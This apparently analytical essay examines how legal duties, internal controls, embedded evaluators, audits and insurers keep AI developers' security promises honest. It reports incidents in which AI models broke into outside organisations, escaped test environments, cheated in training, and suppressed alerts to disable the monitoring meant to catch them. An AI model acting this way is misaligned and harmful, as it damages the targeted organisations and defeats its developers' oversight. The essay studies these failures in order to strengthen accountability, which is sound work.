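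In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had left the private profile data of hundreds of thousands of users open to outside developers for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose the flaw in its next two quarterly reports. It referred investors to its existing warnings that security problems could harm the business, and said those risks had not materially changed.

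In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed shareholders to sue over those reports. It reasoned that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. But it agreed with the lower court that Alphabet's general statements about its commitment to privacy were too vague to support a claim. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Other courts have been less willing to treat such warnings as misleading, and in 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a similar case involving Facebook without deciding the question.

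#### Anthropic's registration statement

The rules are stricter for a registration statement such as an S-1. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable if the statement is materially false or misleading, even if the company believed it was true. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

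In the S-1, Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour in its models "could" result in their "operating outside of our intended controls", as Nolan reports. By then its models had already broken into three organisations. Taken alone, the warning looks like the kind that got Alphabet into trouble. But Anthropic described some risks as having already happened, including hackers' use of AI in high-profile attacks and its own models' growing ability to get around safety techniques. A court would consider the whole filing, along with what investors already knew.

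Unlike Alphabet, which hid its flaw, Anthropic announced its break-ins three months before the S-1 became public. A suit over those incidents would be weak, because it is hard to mislead investors about something that was in the news. Shareholders would have a much better case if Anthropic had known of another serious lapse when the S-1 took effect and left it out.

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares, sold at $83, ended their first day on the Nasdaq at $97.17. That matters because Section 11 ties damages to the offer price. For a buyer who still holds the shares, the most that each share can bring is

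min(P, O) − V,

where P is the price the buyer paid, O is the offer price and V is the value of the share on the day of the suit. Suppose that V falls to $70. Someone who bought at $83 could claim up to $13 a share. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened could also claim only $13, despite losing $41.50. Neither could claim anything while the shares were worth more than $83, and Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that the price had fallen for other reasons.

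Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* in 2023. This is easy for those who bought in the offering itself, but it may be nearly impossible for those who bought on the exchange. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic allowed most employees to sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, and those shares are hard to tell apart from the ones sold in the offering.

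No shareholder appears to have sued over the S-1 so far, but that is weak evidence that the filing was sound. Buyers have a year to sue after they discover a false statement, or should have discovered it, and no more than three years after the offering. They may also have more reason than usual to sue if something is wrong, because they have little power inside the company. The founders control 50.1% of the vote, and *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) notes the company's warning that its structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors.

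Now that Anthropic is listed, a rule the SEC adopted in 2023 also requires it to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. Anthropic would very likely have to report the theft of its best model, but it might not have to report an attack by one of its models on somebody else, because the rule concerns harm to the company's own systems and information.

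### Laws written for AI developers

California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate developers of the most advanced AI models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

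These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they protect unreleased model weights against theft by outsiders and insiders, though they may redact details that would endanger security. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework or about catastrophic risks from its models. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that gives an honest explanation and later corrects it should be protected.

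SB 53 thus comes close to making a broken promise illegal in itself. A company that writes a safeguard into its framework and then fails to apply it can violate the law even if it never told a customer anything false. But only the attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

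Employees may be best placed to notice a violation. SB 53 protects them from retaliation for reporting a violation, or a substantial danger to the public, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who sent OpenAI's board a memo about its security after the 2023 breach, might not have qualified. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

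#### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, and that it had seen no sign this one could. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

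The dispute was largely about how to read OpenAI's own document. Because the developer writes the rule, it can make the rule ambiguous. To enforce it, an attorney general must then persuade a court to accept the stricter reading.

#### Which lapses must a company report?

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The two other kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model using deception to get around its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

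A foreign state could therefore copy an American company's best model without triggering a report in California, as long as nobody was hurt. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the law should go further. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, as OpenAI's own agents had done a month earlier.

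New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it required no reports in 2026. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have covered theft of model weights, unauthorised use and a model acting on its own, if the incident showed an increased risk of severe harm. New York then rewrote the act to follow California's law much more closely, but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

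The European Union goes further than either state. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, whatever the company has promised. Developers must also report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

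A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the act. Developers that sign it must state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it.

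The table gives the likely answers for the main lapses of 2026. The Commission has not published a ruling on any of these lapses, and the California answers follow from the wording of SB 53.

| Lapse | Report due under SB 53? | Report due in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaks of files and source code | No | Probably not |
| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | No, since nobody took weights or was hurt | Unclear; it depends on whether the breach was serious |
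| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Probably not, unless the agents' conduct meets the test for deception | Probably, if the duty covers experimental models |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models | Probably not | Probably for serious breaches by models on the EU market |
| OpenAI agents able to switch off monitoring | Possibly, if they deceived the company and showed greater catastrophic risk | Unclear |

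The last row covers a discovery OpenAI reported in October. According to the Associated Press, agents the company was using internally could suppress alerts and disable the monitoring meant to catch them. This case is probably the best fit for California's deception clause, even though it received far less attention than the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed someone.

The federal government may close part of the gap. In October, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and repair incidents, according to Curi. That could cover far more lapses than SB 53 does. But a government can withdraw an announcement more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute. Companies will also need to know what counts as an incident.

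### Does liability make companies promise less?

The SolarWinds ruling might lead a cautious lawyer to advise a company to take its security statement off the web. SB 53 gives developers another reason to write less, because the state can enforce every safeguard they put in their frameworks. If companies do write less, customers will know less about their security.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Fear of liability may have influenced the rewrite, but Anthropic gave competition as its reason. Fear of liability also can't explain the whole pattern of changes, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun to loosen their promises in the spring of 2025, months before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic became more specific about its current practice while the law was in force.

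The risk also differs between laws. Consumer and securities law mostly punish false statements about the present, so a company can say that it aims to stop attacks by a leading state by 2028 if it means it. SB 53 is more likely to discourage ambitious promises, because it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer can avoid some of this risk by writing its plans as goals in a separate document, as Anthropic does in its roadmap.

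Legislators can stop companies from responding with silence by requiring them to address security. SB 53 does this for model weights but sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could apparently comply by promising and delivering protection only against amateurs. The European duty to provide adequate security sets a minimum, but the Commission and the courts will have to decide what "adequate" means against a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

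A legal minimum standard for every company also weakens the main excuse for promising less, that a less careful rival might go ahead anyway. A company gives up much less by committing to a standard that its rivals must also meet.

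## Which arrangements keep security practice in line with public promises?

Even a testable security promise constrains a company only if someone runs the test and can make the company act on a failure. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both tightened their controls and given outside researchers access. But these researchers mostly study how the models behave, and each company still largely decides what to do when its security fails a test.

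### One promise, step by step

Many developers have promised that only staff who need access to model weights will have it. To keep that promise, a company needs a control, a person responsible for it, a record, a test, a published result and a consequence if the test fails. The table uses Anthropic as the example because it has published more than most rivals.

| Link | What this promise requires | What Anthropic has made public |
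|---|---|---|
| Control | A system that refuses everyone not on an approved list | Two-person approval, a check on each user and multifactor login |
| Person responsible | A manager who approves the list and answers for mistakes in it | A responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, for the whole safety framework |
| Record | A log of every request, approval and entry, which the people in it cannot edit | A goal of central records of all critical AI development work by 1 January 2027 |
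| Test | An outsider who checks the list and tries to get in without permission | Independent assessors, whose attestations are available through its online Trust Center |
| Publication | How many people have access, and what the tester found | A list of ten controls, with the caveats to six of them redacted |
| Consequence | Loss of access, and a halt to work on the model if the failure is serious | A promise to report noteworthy changes in practice |

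The list has to include automated programs as well as people, because both have accounts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This is an improvement, but it also suggests that some accounts had more access than they needed.

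An auditor could start by comparing the access list with the company's staff records. A program can do this for every account, and it will find people who have left or changed jobs. Judging whether everyone else really needs access takes longer, so the auditor will probably check a sample. Suppose that the list has N accounts, that k of them have no good reason to be there, and that the auditor checks n at random. The chance of missing every bad account is roughly

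(1 − n/N)^k.

If 8 of a company's 400 accounts are unjustified, an auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 60% chance of finding none of them, while one who checks 150 has about a 2% chance. A clean result means little unless the company publishes how many accounts the auditor checked. The auditor should also try to reach the weights without permission, because an accurate list of accounts doesn't protect the weights if a backup copy is less secure.

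If an auditor finds one engineer with access he no longer needs, the company can close the account and keep working, but if the auditor finds 60, or breaks in without help, someone has to decide whether to stop work on the model. Companies are likely to decide this badly when a launch is a week away, so they would do better to set in advance which findings will stop work.

### Who can stop the work?

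If a company's rules bar it from releasing a model until security meets a set standard, falling short delays the release. But the company can change the standard, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its ASL-3 promise eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

Release is also a late point to check. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Model weights can also be stolen before release, so a company that wants to protect them should apply the standard before training begins.

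A security chief who can halt other people's work is useful at every stage. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences that took priority over other work, including research. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and Anthropic says most had done so by early summer.

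Anthropic's security effort is the best public evidence that security can override commercial work at an AI company. Anthropic gave up product development for it, months before its models' break-ins became public. But it came just after the March leaks, and Anthropic is the only source for how strict the criteria were. The effort also did not cover model testing, especially by outside firms, where the next failures occurred.

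#### Checking the claim before making it

Companies could avoid some false promises by requiring whoever drafts a public claim to attach the evidence for it. Anthropic's letter to Congress about its break-ins, which it later retracted, was an obvious candidate for this requirement.

Anthropic's August risk report is a subtler example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a speed-up of more than two plausible. The evaluator METR saw both versions and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but a reviewer who had seen the private figures could have asked for wording that conveyed the same uncertainty.

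A review of security practice has to ask for proof that a safeguard is running, not just that it exists. Anthropic has classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but The Next Web, citing the company's own August report, says they did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A reviewer who asked for a week of the classifiers' output, broken down by type of user, would probably have noticed the gap.

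#### Boards and founders

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The committee's chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee uses its powers.

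Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. Its five trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. They can therefore replace directors who neglect security, but that is a clumsy way to deal with one badly protected model.

The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, through a single share. Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders' control could help security, because investors who wanted faster releases could not outvote them. But outside shareholders can do very little if the founders neglect security.

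The arrangement could end if, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the share. A 450-day transition would then begin, after which the founders' and employees' special shares would disappear. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he sees it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

OpenAI's committee has the more useful power for the promise about access to weights, because it can hold back a particular model until the company fixes the problem. Both bodies depend on someone telling them about a problem. Anthropic gives the unredacted version of its safety roadmap to its board, the Trust and all full-time employees. These employees are better placed than trustees to notice that a control doesn't work as described.

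#### Staff who object

Anthropic says it has three internal channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its safety framework. An engineer who knows that a colleague has access they don't need could report it through the anonymous channel. How well that channel works depends on whether staff believe the company will protect them.

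OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he had sent the board a memo about security. He later said that OpenAI had accused him of leaking because he had shared a document about safety and security planning with three outside researchers. By his account, the company also told him that the memo was the reason he was fired and not just warned. OpenAI said that his concerns did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Outsiders can't settle this dispute, but the firing would have given some employees reason to hesitate before raising similar concerns with the board.

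David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, so he was responsible for much of what OpenAI told the public about its safety. In the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson argues that specific rules and new laws are not enough unless the culture also changes. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever had experience keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe.

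In an unofficial reply, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". He added that the practices that worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Mowshowitz goes further than Robinson and argues that people determined to get around a rule will always find a way.

Anthropic's experience supports part of Robinson's argument. Its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use too long. The company had both a rule and a record, but the reviewers either did not take the warnings seriously enough or did not have the time to.

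But a good culture is not enough either. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with considerable effort to build one, and its models still broke into three organisations. An auditor can also measure some effects of culture. For example, a company could record how many warnings its reviewers dismissed and how many of those turned out to be right. If many were right, the company needs better reviewers or more of them.

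### Working controls or repairs?

After break-ins by its models came to light in July 2026, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped its riskier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, though some high-risk training environments remained off.

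Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the correct set-up of the test environment. It added a classifier that monitors for escape attempts by a model, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow new rules. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. The model's instructions should state what it may and may not touch. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably stop a model that goes out of bounds.

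These measures are sensible, but they came only after the failures. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, published a follow-up letter to Anthropic noting that the earliest break-in went undetected for about three months. The signatories saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later conceded that it had no warning of such severe misbehaviour from its pre-release audits. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including one that gives the model a badly configured task it cannot solve by permitted means.

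Some of Anthropic's earlier actions look more like working controls. In February it noticed signs that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat in training and threw away three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them. It put the flawed ones back only after fixing them.

Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then put it through simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems, more so than several of Anthropic's publicly available models did in the same simulations. This is good evidence that flawed environments can make a model dangerous, and so that removing them helps. The experiment doesn't show how many flawed environments Anthropic had missed, and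 the company suspects that those it missed contributed to the real break-ins.

OpenAI's pauses followed a similar course. In August it suspended internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, and it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its network access. OpenAI stopped that run, the Press Trust of India reported, and then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved.

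The new controls had failed to contain the agent, but OpenAI acted within days, whereas it had not discovered June's intrusion into Australian health statistics until August. When prevention fails, controls should ensure that a company finds the failure quickly and stops work because of it. Both companies were better at this in September than in June. But most of the improvement came after public embarrassment, and neither company's record yet shows that the improvement would last through a year without such embarrassment and with a rival about to launch.

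### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with employee-level access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR such access (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November.

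| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six people with company hardware, office space and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Tests of the models, including adversarial ones | Early stage; more limited access and publication rights than METR |
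| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two published reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

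None of these evaluators has a public assignment to check who can access the model weights. METR comes closest, since its team at Anthropic can report on the company's practices and the risk reports it reviews cover security. But METR specialises in what models can do, and testing access controls requires professional penetration testers. The programme therefore does more to keep practice in line with promises about containing models than with those about preventing theft.

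#### Is it employee-level access?

METR has real access at Anthropic, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. OpenAI's terms are much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for security or commercial reasons. It also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

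In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. Such access matters for the promise about weights because an engineer may casually mention a shortcut that appears in no official document. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

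Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that the four groups are well chosen and the work is valuable, but that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge. In November, OpenAI kept part of the large promise it had made in September, and it may still widen the access, since it calls this a first phase.

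#### Who decides what the public sees?

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what they cover. Apollo Research has a comparable right to explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly.

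These rights improve on the arrangement in 2025, when METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk. METR asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which the report's argument depended, but could not publish the answers at the time. Under the same arrangement for the promise about weights, readers would learn that an auditor had asked who was on the access list, but not what the company had replied.

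A right to publish can still leave readers with little evidence to check. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a November study separate from the embedded programme, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know what was left out.

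That study also shows that METR can say publicly that a company has crossed a safety threshold but cannot make the company act on it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, by her reading, Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety framework for "dramatic acceleration" of research. In a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the framework.

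#### Too few people, or too many?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave much unreviewed. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his view. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

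Six people can check a few narrow promises thoroughly, though. A team that small can test whether outsiders can get at the weights of one model, but judging whether Anthropic is safe is too big a job for it. The evaluators will be more useful if they say which claims they tested and which they didn't get to.

Giving evaluators access also creates a security risk, since a spy could bribe or deceive any of them. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, which began with a contractor's employee, shows that the danger is real. But the risk depends on the kind of access. An evaluator can read the access log, question the engineers and watch a tester try to break in without being able to copy a model. Anthropic's decision to keep its model architecture off limits probably does little to hinder METR's security checks. Keeping evaluators away from staff, as OpenAI largely does, hinders them more than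 withholding the architecture does, and protects the weights much less.

### Paying for an independent opinion

Both companies choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets these conditions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

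Accenture fits it much less well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but its staff may be reluctant to embarrass a partner whose products they help sell.

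According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company has protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project resembles contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's findings may help OpenAI's researchers a great deal, but customers should not treat them as an independent assessment.

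A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there had to commission pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Security is harder to measure than pollution, but an auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer has the same incentive to report favorably. AI developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator or independent body could choose the auditor.

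Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reported.

### Audits and the White House accord

The promise about weights is better suited to an audit, which checks a company's claims against a standard, than to an evaluation, which investigates what a model or company does. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies. At the first level, auditors have limited time and access to private information, much as in existing outside tests. At the fourth, they verify claims continuously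 and could detect an attempt to deceive them. This level might satisfy governments that had signed a treaty.

Customers can learn more about how thorough an audit was from its level than from a bare statement that the company "passed an audit". At the lowest level, an auditor might read the company's list of people with access to the weights, while at the highest, the auditor would need a way to confirm that the list was complete. METR's arrangement at Anthropic goes beyond a brief outside test but falls well short of the fourth level, because METR still relies on the company to show it the relevant systems.

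State legislators have also taken up audits. Illinois SB 315 concerns independent audits of AI developers. California's AB 1405, as passed by the state Assembly in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors, restrict their conflicts of interest and let people report misconduct. These measures would help address auditors' bias toward the developers they audit, but would not by themselves require a developer to hire an auditor or specify what the auditor must test.

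On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, and is not enforceable in court. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with external auditors *or* evaluators. If so, a company could comply by inviting researchers to study its models, without having its security audited.

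The accord has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its four assessments to the accord. But OpenAI might have arranged them anyway, since it was facing public anger over the summer's incidents and Altman had already promised embedded evaluators. The accord is most useful as a list of bodies that each signatory should now have. A journalist can ask Meta or xAI who its auditor is, and would learn something even from a refusal to answer.

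Companies may comply only on paper. A developer could appoint a committee that never meets without the chief executive, and hire an auditor only to confirm that a policy exists. Auditors should also test what happens when somebody breaks the rules. For example, they should request access to the model weights without a good reason and see whether anybody refuses.

### What customers and insurers can demand

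Large customers can penalize a company for a failed test without waiting for a legislature to act. Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers that each paid at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, including about 250 that paid $10 million or more. A customer of that size can ask to see an audit report before it signs. It can also write into the contract a right to leave if an auditor finds that the company has misdescribed its security.

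Cloud companies have still more influence. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others sell Claude through their marketplaces, which brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But they also sell competing models and earn money from Anthropic's success, so they have mixed incentives to be strict about its security.

Most customers will probably push companies much harder to protect customer data than to protect the model, since they might never notice if a foreign state copied Claude's weights.

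An insurer that has agreed to cover the damage from a theft has a more direct interest in preventing it. Insurers that sell cyber cover commonly ask about measures such as multifactor login, and they can charge more or refuse a claim if the answers are false. Anthropic could then lose money if it broke its promise about access. But the company warned in its S-1 that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. Insurers may therefore help prevent ordinary breaches, but none has agreed to cover the theft or misuse of a very dangerous model.
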